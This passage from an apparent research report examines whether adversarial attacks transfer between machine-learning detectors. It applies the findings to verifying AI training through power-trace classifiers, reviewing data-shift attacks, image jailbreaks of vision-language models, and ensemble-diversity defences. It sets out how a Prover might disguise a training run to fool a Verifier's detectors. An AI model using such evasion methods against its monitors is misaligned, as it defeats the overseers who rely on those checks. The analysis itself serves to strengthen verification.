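They also found an attack that needs no surrogate. It computes the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then shifts every 3 towards the average 7 and every 7 towards the average 3. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98% to 39%, a neural network's from 99% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from nearly 100% to 76%. On the malware data, the same method changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features per app and reduced the accuracy of two detectors from above 94% to 65% and 72%. A Prover could try the equivalent by averaging its own training and inference traces and shifting one kind towards the other. The Verifier could make the same calculation and include the result in its tests.

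Tramèr and colleagues then showed that transfer is not inevitable. They used the same images of 3s and 7s, on which attacks had transferred more than 60% of the time between a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of two pixels. They set two pixels in the centre of every image to have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel alone helps to identify the digit, so the linear model ignored them. The quadratic model relied on their product, which is always negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. Both models were still easy to fool, the linear one with the usual alterations and the quadratic one by changing whether the two pixels had the same sign, but neither attack worked on the other model.

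So two models can be accurate and fragile without sharing a weakness if the data contain two separate clues and each model uses a different one. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset is like this. Using two such models would also give a Verifier only limited protection, because in their example an attacker who made both alterations at once fooled both models.

### Whether the weakness lies in the data

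If separately trained models rely on the same fragile patterns, those patterns might be a real part of the task, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and non-robust if a small alteration can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any useful pattern, even one that people can't see or that an attacker can alter.

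In their main experiment, they trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then took each training photograph, say of a dog, chose another class, say "cat", and altered the picture slightly until the network classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, the new training set showed dogs labelled as cats, ships labelled as frogs and so on. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

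| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network had learned to recognise real cats by training on pictures that looked like dogs and other things. Only the alterations connected those pictures to the label "cat", so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. The first network had therefore responded to usually reliable evidence when it labelled the altered dog a cat, rather than simply malfunctioning.

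The fixed rule makes the result more convincing. When the labels are random, an alteration might add a faint trace of a visible cat, and the researcher Gabriel Goh found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, every dog is labeled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. Leakage therefore can't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

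Ilyas and colleagues also trained five other network designs on the mislabelled pictures. When the same designs were given ordinary training instead, adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the ones that had learned more from the mislabelled pictures. This fits the view that an attack transfers because both networks use the same non-robust patterns. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just five designs and some may simply be better at picking up any faint pattern.

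If this view is right, verifiers built by separate teams could still fail together. Suppose the standard software for training causes a small, regular ripple in a chip's current. Using the ripple makes a detector more accurate on honest examples, so several national teams could each build a detector that relies on it. A Prover who rewrote the software to remove the ripple would fool them all. Buying chips separately or hiring different engineers would not help, because the ripple would be in every team's recordings.

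### Rival explanations

An older explanation holds that adversarial examples are flukes, caused by gaps in a particular training sample or by the strange geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If they came from the sample, verifiers built separately on different data should mostly fail on different inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on two halves of their data, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. But some adversarial examples do seem to be flukes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network learned nothing from them in the mislabelling experiment. A detector can therefore have weaknesses of its own as well as shared ones, and which of them a Prover finds may depend on how it searches.

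Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust patterns help a network that learns from labelled examples, but they question whether the patterns are part of the task itself. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that kept only the robust or only the non-robust patterns, and trained networks on them by several methods. Some methods used no labels. For example, a network might learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and a simple classifier is then fitted to what it has learned. Every method kept at least 79% of its accuracy on natural images when trained on robust patterns, but the worst kept only 31% when trained on non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

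Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning. If so, three governments' classifiers, each trained on labelled power traces, could share many weaknesses. A detector that first learned to predict the next moment of a trace, and only later learned to label traces, might not share them. Li and colleagues studied images, so this hypothesis would need to be tested on detectors.

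More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A network often has to represent more properties of its input than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them along directions that partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off one property, it also picks up some of the others:

reading of property j = strength of j + sum over other properties i of (strength of i × overlap between i and j)

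For example, if three directions are spread evenly in a plane, any two overlap by −0.5, so adding 1 to one property lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. Ordinary inputs contain few properties at once, so the errors stay small. An attacker can change many properties slightly, choosing whether to raise or lower each one so that the errors add up in one reading.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this with small networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each network received evidence for several classes, compressed it into a set number of dimensions, and had to name the class with the most evidence. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, the best attack closely followed the pattern of overlaps.

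They then compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When inputs came in correlated pairs, the rate was 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way and the rate was 98%.

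The same task does not always produce the same weaknesses. All these networks had to name the class with the most evidence, yet the chance that an attack transferred between them ranged from almost zero to almost certain. It depended on how tightly the correlations in the data constrained the solution. If this explanation holds, attacks should transfer well between separately built detectors when the traces that every team records have the same strong correlations. With weaker correlations, the detectors would be more likely to fail separately.

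Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in the small networks. In image classifiers, they tested whether overlap predicts the form an attack takes, such as whether altering a truck image to be classified as a car also raises the score for "ship". The correlation between prediction and attack was 0.89 when ten classes were represented in two dimensions, and 0.16 with ten dimensions. They describe superposition as sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. How much superposition would matter for a workload detector is also unclear, since the detector may have only three classes. Three classes fit easily into three dimensions, so any harmful overlap would have to be among the intermediate properties that the detector computes.

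Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored up to 100 properties in 20 dimensions, more superposition led to more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced both. No one can directly adjust superposition in a standard image classifier, so there they could show only that models trained to resist attacks appear, by an indirect measure, to have less of it. They proposed that superposition also explains transfer but ran no transfer experiment. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that a formula for attacks that exploit overlap does not by itself establish that overlap causes the vulnerability.

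The two accounts are partly compatible. Stevinson and colleagues present theirs as a complement to explanations based on data, and in both accounts the data lead separately trained models to the same weakness. But they suggest different remedies. If the fragile patterns are part of the task, the Verifier has to stop its detectors from using them, which may reduce accuracy. If the weakness comes from crowded representations, the Verifier could try giving its detectors more capacity.

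### What newer tests have found

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support a narrower claim than the early results suggested. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer strongly between closely related designs, such as smaller and larger versions of the same network, but that attacks on ordinary models are otherwise more specific to the model. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), ordinary classifiers shared almost no sensitivity, and attacks transferred weakly unless both models had been trained for robustness.

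The largest of these tests used detectors of deepfakes, which are fake or manipulated images of real people. Like a workload detector, a deepfake detector faces someone trying to pass one thing off as another. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built 60 detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (initial training on either general images or face recognition) and five sets of fake images. They used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fakes against each detector, then tested the altered images on all the others.

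On average, only 7% of the altered fakes got past another detector under the first method and 20% under the second, but the rate was much higher between detectors that shared certain characteristics. Under the first method, it was 22 percentage points higher between detectors with the same network design. Under the second, it was 21 points higher with the same pretraining and 19 points higher with the same training data. Each comparison held the other characteristics fixed, so other similarities between the detectors do not fully explain the gaps. National teams that start from the same public model, or train on the same published traces, would give up some of the independence they hoped for.

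The averages also understate what a well-equipped attacker might do. Mamede and colleagues considered an attacker whose surrogates neither shared the target's design nor were trained on all the fake images used to train the target. For each fake, they checked whether any version made on any of these surrogates, by either method, got past the target. On average, at least one did for 64% of the fakes, so even detectors chosen to be dissimilar shared a good deal of weakness. This figure is an upper limit for this pool, however, because it counts a fake if any of its 60 or 80 versions got through, while a Prover would have to choose a version without seeing the Verifier's verdict.

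## The view that transfer is too unreliable for a cheat to count on

A Prover that has to choose one disguise without seeing the Verifier's verdict may decide not to cheat. On this view, high transfer rates come from laboratory settings that favour the attacker. The surrogate and the target were often trained on the same data, and a failed attempt has no consequences for the experimenter. A state hiding a training run would face a detector it had never seen, and one failure could expose the whole programme. Even if detectors share many weaknesses, the Prover might not know which ones.

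### Fooling a model and choosing its answer

An attack can be unaimed, meaning that any wrong answer will do, or aimed at a particular wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared the two kinds on five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and picked an unrelated wrong label for each. They altered the photographs to fool one network, or four at once, and tested them on a network they had not used to make the alterations.

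| Surrogates | Unseen network gives any wrong label | Unseen network gives the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four | 94–100% | 11–46% |

The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, so a small alteration computed on one should barely affect another, and very small alterations did transfer poorly. The alterations in the table were much larger, typically 17 to 31 brightness levels out of 255. For one photograph that Liu and colleagues mapped, each network gave the correct label only in a small region around the original, and these regions largely overlapped. A large alteration could therefore make all the networks mislabel the photograph, but they disagreed about the labels further out. On the mapped plane, no network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker moving within it could not have produced most target labels.

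They also sent photographs altered to receive a chosen label to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the photographs made using four networks, 76% received irrelevant labels, but only 18% received a label close to the chosen one. For photographs made using one network, the figures were 57% and 2%.

### Attacks on commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested image services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They criticized earlier studies for often giving the attacker the target's training data or using a target no more complex than the surrogate. For each of two tasks, they made 36,000 images by altering 200 photographs under 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack.

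For the first task, object recognition, they averaged the results over the 162 combinations that used their main surrogate design. Depending on the service, it failed to give the correct label for 6.4% to 23.2% of the images, and gave the surrogate's wrong label for 2.9% to 10.0%. The first rate, as defined, would also count photographs that a service misread without any alteration, so the attacks may have caused fewer errors than it suggests. Papernot and colleagues had been far more successful against Google's and Amazon's classifiers, but on a simpler task and with surrogates trained on the targets' own answers.

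These averages describe an attacker who picks a combination at random. A skilled Prover would try to choose better, but Mao and colleagues found few rules to guide the choice. Starting from a pretrained surrogate made unaimed attacks slightly worse and aimed ones slightly better. Among four sizes of one network design, the second largest made the best surrogate by about 8 percentage points, and the other three did about equally well. They concluded that training a good surrogate takes trial and error, which a Prover can't do against a detector whose verdicts it never sees.

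Larger overall changes did transfer better. In one test, the researchers randomly made each pixel lighter or darker by a tenth of the full range, and drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. The resulting images fooled the four services 16.5% to 39.1% of the time, more often than many attacks that used gradients.

Mao and colleagues urge the companies to take transfer seriously, because even an inexperienced attacker can sometimes succeed more than 20% of the time at very little cost. That rate is good for someone who uploads thousands of banned images and loses nothing when a filter stops most of them, but poor for a state with a single secret programme.

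### Images that fooled only the models they were made for

Transfer has failed most strikingly in vision-language models, which answer questions about text and images together. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 of these models to try to make images that would elicit harmful answers. An image made on one model always worked on that model but on no other, even one that shared its image-processing or text-producing component. Images made on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

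The image attack transferred only between near-copies, and only partially. When two models had started from identical components and trained on overlapping data, an image made for one raised the other's score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training also weakened the attack. After two more passes through the same training data, the original model's score under attack had fallen to about 40%, not far above the 30% it reached without an attack. If workload detectors behave the same way, a Verifier could make a stolen copy less useful by continuing to train the detector between inspections.

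Schaeffer and colleagues did find an exception. An image they made on eight models, all very similar to the target, worked almost as well as a direct attack, though it still failed if the target had gone through two stages of training instead of one. So the number of surrogates mattered less than how closely they resembled the target, and a Prover with dozens of detectors of its own could still be practising on ones too different from the target.

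These results may exaggerate a Prover's difficulties. A harmful answer is a long and specific output, so the attack was in effect aimed at a particular result, while a Prover needs only a one-word verdict. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that an image may have so many adjustable values that the attack can exploit the peculiarities of eight models separately, without finding a weakness they share. A Prover that can change only a few features of a training program has less room to exploit each surrogate separately, so a disguise that beat all of them might be more likely to beat an unseen detector too. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they do not claim that transferable images are impossible.

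### A benchmark of published attacks

Claims about how well attacks transfer are themselves unreliable. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 published attacks and tested them under common conditions. In most tests, they used one network to alter 1,000 photographs, changing no pixel by more than 16 levels out of 255, then tested the altered photographs on seven other ordinary networks and five with defences.

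| Unaimed attack | Success on a network of a similar type (VGG-16) | Success on a network of a different type (ViT) | Success on a network that cleans its images first (DiffPure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, a basic attack in small steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| VMI-FGSM, an established baseline | 70.8% | 31.9% | 22.9% |
| AI-FGTM, published later | 52.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| AdaMSI-FGM, published later | 64.6% | 15.1% | 13.4% |
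| OPS, the strongest attack here | 98.8% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

Several newer attacks did worse than the baseline, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier papers compared attacks unfairly. A Prover that relied on those papers to choose an attack could have picked a poor one.

But the benchmark also weakens the case for relying on transfer to fail. Using a single surrogate, the strongest attack fooled each of the seven unseen ordinary networks at least 90% of the time. Its lowest success rate was 60.9%, against one of the defended networks. Even the weakest attacks succeeded about 40% of the time against that network, presumably because it makes many mistakes on unaltered photographs.

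Aimed attacks have improved too. One made the seven ordinary networks output the attacker's chosen label between 42% and 94% of the time, compared with the 0–4% that Liu and colleagues got from one surrogate. But of nine aimed attacks that work by transforming the image, eight succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the five defences. The ninth, a version of OPS, succeeded 36% to 49% of the time.

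A Prover would need a similar benchmark for workload detectors. It could build one in secret by training many detectors and testing each disguise on detectors not used to create it. This would remove much of the guesswork that Mao and colleagues describe, but the Prover still could not check whether the real detector resembled any of its own.

### What a failed attempt costs

Suppose a hidden training run is worth 100 units to the Prover, and exposure would cost it 100. With a 40% chance of success, the expected result is:

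0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20

The Prover does better by complying. More generally, if a cheat succeeds with probability *q*, cheating is worthwhile only when the loss from exposure is less than *q*/(1 − *q*) times the gain from success.

| Chance that the disguise works | Cheating pays if the loss is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 times the gain |
| 40% | 0.67 times the gain |
| 90% | 9 times the gain |
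| 99% | 99 times the gain |

A mediocre transfer rate can therefore deter a cheat even when the penalty is modest, but deterrence at a very high rate requires a penalty that states may be unable to impose. Deterrence depends on the Prover's own estimate of the rate, so a government that believes a disguise will work 40% of the time will not be tempted by it, even if it would actually work 90% of the time.

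If a cheat has a 40% chance of fooling each of three detectors and the detectors fail independently, the chance of fooling all three is 6.4%. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if the loss from exposure were less than 7% of the gain from success. If the detectors always fail together, the chance stays at 40%.

Repeated checks raise the same problem. A large training run lasts for months, and a Verifier might record its power draw many times. If the Prover had an independent 40% chance of passing each check, its chance of passing ten would be about 1 in 10,000. But the disguise may consistently work or consistently fail against a given detector, in which case a Prover that passes the first check will probably pass the rest. Most transfer studies measure how many different images fool a model once, so their results don't show which case applies.

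The example also assumes that a failed attempt exposes the violation, but a detector's flag would often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could respond to ambiguous signs by first asking for clarification, then investigating, and later demanding a temporary shutdown or imposing partial penalties. When asked for clarification, a Prover could blame a faulty meter and stop the run. If only half of failed attempts led to exposure and the rest carried no penalty, the expected result would rise from −20 to +10, and the same 40% chance would become tempting.

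Keeping records could shift the odds back toward the Verifier. Baker and colleagues propose securely storing the Prover's programs so that the Verifier can check them again when its methods improve. If the Verifier also stored power traces, a disguise would have to fool future detectors as well. A disguise with a 90% chance of passing today and a 50% chance of then passing a later check would succeed only 45% of the time.

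However, a Prover that is unlikely to fool one kind of check may still cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational Prover will target whichever part of the regime is least likely to catch it. It might build a hidden data centre instead of disguising a training run.

### Detectors with only two verdicts

The poor record of targeted attacks matters less if a detector's only outputs are "training" and "inference", because any mistake about a hidden training run then produces the label the Prover wants, "inference". This objection does not assume that the Prover has any access to the detector.

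Having only two possible verdicts removes the extra difficulty of aiming an attack, but it does not make transfer reliable. In the second task that Mao and colleagues studied, three of the services classified photographs of faces as male or female, so the aimed and unaimed rates were the same. Those rates were low, averaging between 2.8% and 11.7% depending on the service and the direction of the error. One possible reason is that a photograph with one possible wrong label has only one boundary to cross, whereas one with 999 is close to many. The deepfake detectors that Mamede and colleagues tested also had two verdicts, and most attacks on one detector failed against another.

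An attack's success rate can also depend on the direction of the error. Baidu's service misread 11.7% of altered photographs of men and 6.9% of those of women, while Alibaba's misread 4.9% and 8.2%, respectively. A Verifier should therefore measure how often disguised training passes as inference, because an average over both kinds of error could hide a high rate of the kind that helps the Prover.

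A Verifier could make the Prover's task harder by having the detector check whether a power trace matches the specific workload the Prover declared. The Prover would then have to imitate that workload's signature, which is much more like a targeted attack. But the Prover chooses what to declare, so it can pick whichever workload is easiest to imitate.

### What repeated inspections reveal

Another objection depends on the Prover being able to see or infer the Verifier's verdicts. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 answers from each commercial classifier to train effective surrogates. A Prover could not safely collect answers by submitting hidden training runs, but it could submit lawful workloads. For example, it might run inference with regular dips in power, like those of an optimizer update, and see whether the Verifier asked for an explanation.

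A policy of asking for clarification first would therefore give the Prover information about the detector. At one answer a day, 800 answers would take more than two years, but a Verifier that asked about individual chips in a large data centre could reveal that many much sooner. The Verifier could limit the damage by delaying its questions, or by also asking about some workloads that the detector had not flagged. But delay would give a cheat more time, and the extra questions would burden honest Provers.

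### Whether a detector can stay secret

A Prover that obtains the detector can attack it directly and no longer needs transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues succeeded against every model they attacked directly, and so did Liu and colleagues' main non-targeted attack. The argument from unreliable transfer therefore depends on keeping the detector secret, which may conflict with the Prover's own need for security.

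Baker and colleagues discuss a design that uses Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined private data without showing the data to one another. The Prover can read the program in advance to check that it will not leak the Prover's model. The program could still load test questions that the Prover never sees, provided that it restricts what the tests can access and releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues note that showing the Prover more of the tests could make them easier to cheat. They would also use Confidential Computing to protect the weights of an AI model that inspects the Prover's code, and it could presumably hide the weights of a workload detector too.

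The Prover would still have reasons to ask for more openness. If it knows which tests the Verifier will run, it can predict some of the information that should leave the secure computer and notice anything extra. Baker and colleagues also suggest that all parties use the same open-source sensor designs, so that nobody can hide spying equipment in them. The Prover could then reproduce the detector's measurements exactly, even without the weights, and train its surrogates on the same kind of data.

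Secrecy also makes it harder for the other parties to trust the detector. If a government will not let them test its detector, they have to accept the government's figure for the miss rate, and they cannot find out whether the detector misses the same disguises as theirs do.

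## The view that models can be trained to fail differently

Engineers could train detectors to have different blind spots rather than hope that separately built ones do. A network is normally trained only to reduce its loss on labelled examples. Since 2019, researchers have trained several networks together and added a penalty for similarity, aiming for networks that are both accurate and different. Some methods try to make the networks' wrong answers differ, while others target their gradients, the fragile patterns they rely on or the workings of each layer.

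### Spreading out the wrong answers

Older research on ensembles defined diversity as making different mistakes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) rejected that definition in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. Modern networks make few mistakes on their training data, so training them to make different ones would reduce their accuracy. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), leaves each network's top answer alone and trains the networks to differ in the probabilities they assign to the other answers.

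Given a photograph of a dog, each network assigns a probability to every label. Drop the probability of "dog" and scale the rest to a standard length, and each network has an arrow with one entry per wrong label. ADP measures diversity as the squared volume of the box that these arrows span. It is 1 if all the arrows are at right angles and 0 if two of them coincide. Training then minimises:

sum of the networks' losses − α × entropy of their average prediction − β × log(diversity)

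Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the labels. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect without the entropy term, because each network would still put all its probability on "dog". With both terms, three networks that sort images into ten classes should ideally divide the nine wrong labels, three each. If one network's leftover probability goes to cat, frog and ship, and another's goes to plane, truck and deer, an attack that makes one of them answer "cat" is less likely to work on the other.

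ADP seemed to do little harm to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each of three networks had an error rate of about 8.5% with ordinary training and between 9.3% and 9.9% with ADP, while the error rate of their averaged answer fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. But a Verifier that acts on a flag from any one detector would not benefit from the averaging, and would probably get more false alarms with ADP.

ADP also needs several possible wrong answers. A detector that can answer only "training" or "inference" has one wrong answer, so every network's arrow is the same and the diversity is always zero. Adding a class for non-AI workloads allows only two different detectors, and both wrong answers might suit the Prover.

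### Pulling the gradients apart

An attack made on a surrogate carries over in proportion to the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, so an obvious remedy is to penalise that cosine. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, did this with a gradient alignment loss (GAL), which adds the following term for each training example:

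log(sum over all pairs of networks of e^(cosine between the pair's gradients))

The most similar pairs contribute most to the sum. For three networks, the term is smallest when the gradients point 120 degrees apart. The gradients then cancel out, so any small step that raises two of the losses must lower the third. That would be ideal for a Verifier that acts on any single flag, because no small change could fool all three networks.

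However, a gradient describes the loss only very close to an input. *TRS* points out that two models can have almost the same boundary between classes and still have perpendicular gradients nearly everywhere, just as two zigzag fences can follow the same property line with their panels at different angles. An attack that takes many small steps and recalculates its direction after each one will cross both boundaries. When the researchers penalised only the cosine between gradients, three networks kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a single-step attack, but their accuracy fell to zero against a 50-step attack of half the size.

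*TRS* gives an upper bound on transfer that includes this effect:

chance of transfer ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Transfer here means that both models classify the original input correctly and the altered one wrongly. L₁ and L₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and m is the smallest loss of either model for any wrong label on a real input. ε is the distance by which the attacker can change an input. B is the greatest length of either model's gradient, and S is the largest cosine between the two gradients on any input. β is the fastest rate at which either gradient changes as the input changes, so smoother models have a lower β. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

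The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, because a step that must fool both models can do no better than split that angle. The last term allows for the loss curving away from the straight line that the gradient predicts. Suppose that L₁ = L₂ = 0.05, m = 4, and ε = B = 1:

| Gradients | Smooth models (β = 0.5) | Rough models (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel (S = 1) | At most 6.7% | No guarantee |
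| Perpendicular (S = 0) | At most 5.6% | At most 34% |

In this example, smoothing the models reduces the upper bound far more than making their gradients less similar. Transfer also has a lower bound, which rises with the similarity of the gradients, so attacks on smooth models with closely aligned gradients must transfer at least some of the time.

The upper bound would rarely guarantee anything about a real detector. One confident mistake on one ordinary input brings m close to zero and makes the denominator negative, and a detector that misses 5% of violations probably makes many such mistakes. The formula is more useful as a guide to what engineers should train for. *TRS* accordingly adds a penalty with two parts for each pair of networks:

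a × |cosine between their gradients| + b × greatest combined length of their gradients near the example

Taking the absolute value of the cosine pushes the gradients towards right angles rather than opposite directions. The researchers regard opposite gradients as contradiction, not diversity. Shortening the gradients tends to make a network smoother, but shortening them only at each example leaves the surrounding region rough, so the penalty uses the worst point near each example. Penalising gradient length only at the examples gave 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step attack, compared with 51% for the full method.

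Most of the improvement came from the smoothness penalty, which makes each network harder to fool. The cosine penalty, which makes the networks different from one another, added only a little. Under a stronger version of the attack, networks trained with the smoothness penalty alone kept 81% accuracy on handwritten digits and 13.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding the cosine penalty raised these figures to 85% and 15.1%.

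### Training on each other's weak points

DVERGE, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes use of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Take a picture of a dog and alter it slightly until network A's internal reading of it resembles that of a ship. Ilyas and colleagues gave pictures of this kind the label that the network saw. DVERGE keeps the label "dog" and trains networks B and C on the picture, so that they learn to ignore the patterns that misled A. Network A trains in the same way on pictures altered against B and C. Each network therefore minimises:

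sum over the other networks of (its own loss on pictures altered against that network, with the original labels)

This resembles adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples with the correct labels, except that the attacks here target the other members of the ensemble.

*TRS* tested all four methods against an attacker with no access to the target ensemble. The attacker used ordinary ensembles as surrogates to make 18 altered versions of each photograph, and succeeded if any version fooled the target.

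| Training of the target ensemble | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy after a change of about 5 brightness levels | After about 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 91.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 58.9% | 22.0% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 69.0% | 28.2% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 76.1% | 55.0% |

Three of the methods greatly reduced transfer but lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. ADP barely helped, even though Pang and colleagues had reported that attacks transferred less between members of an ADP ensemble. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) had selected ADP for independent testing to check whether attacks prepared on a surrogate would fail against it, as they should if training prevents transfer.

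These figures may overstate how well GAL would protect a Verifier, because the surrogates were ordinary ensembles, and a Prover who knew that the Verifier used GAL would train its surrogates with GAL too. They may also understate it, because the attacker only had to fool the average of the three networks, which it can do by making one or two of them very confident in the wrong answer. To get past a Verifier that acts on any single flag, the attacker would have to fool all three.

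### When smoothness makes models more alike

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that smoothed networks, whose outputs change more slowly with the input, are individually harder to fool, but that attacks transfer between them more often. Consistent with this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that attacks transferred weakly unless both models had been trained for robustness.

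Two detectors can share fewer failures even when the transfer rate between them rises. Suppose an attack fools detector A 90% of the time and half of those successes also fool detector B, a transfer rate of 50%. Then 45% of disguised runs get past both. If smoothing cuts the attack's success against A to 30% but raises the transfer rate to 80%, only 24% get past both. The pair is safer, although adding B helps less than before.

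*LOTOS* (2024) describes a method meant to keep the benefit of smoothness without the extra transfer. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a grid of weights, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others, so small changes in the most stretched directions affect later layers most. LOTOS penalises a pair of networks if their corresponding layers stretch the same directions most. A change that one network amplifies should then have less effect on the other.

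### Choosing among models that are equally good

Training a new ensemble may be unnecessary if enough different models already exist. For most tasks, many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, and statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker targets the best model and the defender switches to another from the set.

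They start from a simple inequality. On any collection of attacked inputs:

|error rate of the other model − error rate of the attacked model| ≤ share of inputs on which the two disagree

If an attack fools the best model 90% of the time and another model disagrees with it on only 10% of the attacked inputs, the other model must still fail on at least 80%. Disagreement is therefore necessary for protection. With several labels it isn't sufficient, because two models can give different wrong answers. For detectors with two verdicts, though, any disagreement about a disguised training run means that one of them has caught it, which gives an exact result:

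share that both miss = (A's miss rate + B's miss rate − share on which they disagree) / 2

If A misses 90% of the disguised runs, B misses 50%, and they disagree on 60%, both miss 40%.

Hsu and colleagues proved a version of the gradient-alignment formula for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. An attack of size η on the best model reduces another model's safety margin by η times the length of its weight vector times the cosine between the two weight vectors. Under one common loss function, and with weight vectors of length 1, the attack multiplies the other model's loss by e^(η × cosine). If η = 2, the attack multiplies the loss by about 6 for a model with a cosine of 0.9, and by about 1.2 for one with a cosine of 0.1. The result also shows that some kinds of variety don't protect against a shared attack. For example, two models with parallel boundaries a short distance apart can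 disagree on many inputs, but the same attack pushes inputs towards both boundaries.

Another of their theorems concerns a majority vote. Suppose that an attack fools each of *k* models with probability at most *p*, where *p* is below one half, and that no two models' failures have a correlation above ρ. Then:

chance that the majority fails ≤ v / (v + k(½ − p)²), where v = p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

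The factor 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ limits the effective number of votes on a correlated panel. If *p* is 20% and ρ is 0.5, the upper bound on the panel's failure rate never falls below 47%, however many models vote. The true failure rate could be much lower. At that *p*, though, the theorem guarantees that a very large panel is safer than a single member only if ρ is below about 0.14. It also doesn't cover an attack that fools each model more than half the time, which should worry a Verifier most.

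To see how much variety real data allow, Hsu and colleagues listed the near-best decision trees for six datasets, such as records of loans and criminal reoffending, and found roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million for each. They then attacked the best tree. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to resist the attack better. The link was strong in four datasets and weaker in the other two.

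They also attacked up to ten trees at once. The more trees an attack had to fool, the worse it did against each of them, and finding such attacks took an exhaustive search that grows exponentially with the number of trees. This is encouraging for detectors that use trees on summary statistics of power traces. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because an attacker can simply combine their gradients.

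Switching helped less in their test on photographs of animals. They used ten models that shared one image-processing component but reasoned differently from its output. The models averaged 97% accuracy. An attack on one model cut its accuracy to 44% and the accuracy of the other nine to 62%. Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer, since switching models recovers 18 percentage points. But two thirds of the drop in accuracy carried over to the other nine models.

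### Attacks aimed at the whole ensemble

All these methods have to withstand an attacker who knows about them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences against adaptive attacks. Two had components designed to complement each other. The third joined three detectors of altered images that different research groups had developed separately, so it is the closest of the three to a panel of national verifiers. The attacker could get past each combined defence with only small changes to the image, but the attacker knew how every component worked, and a Prover might not.

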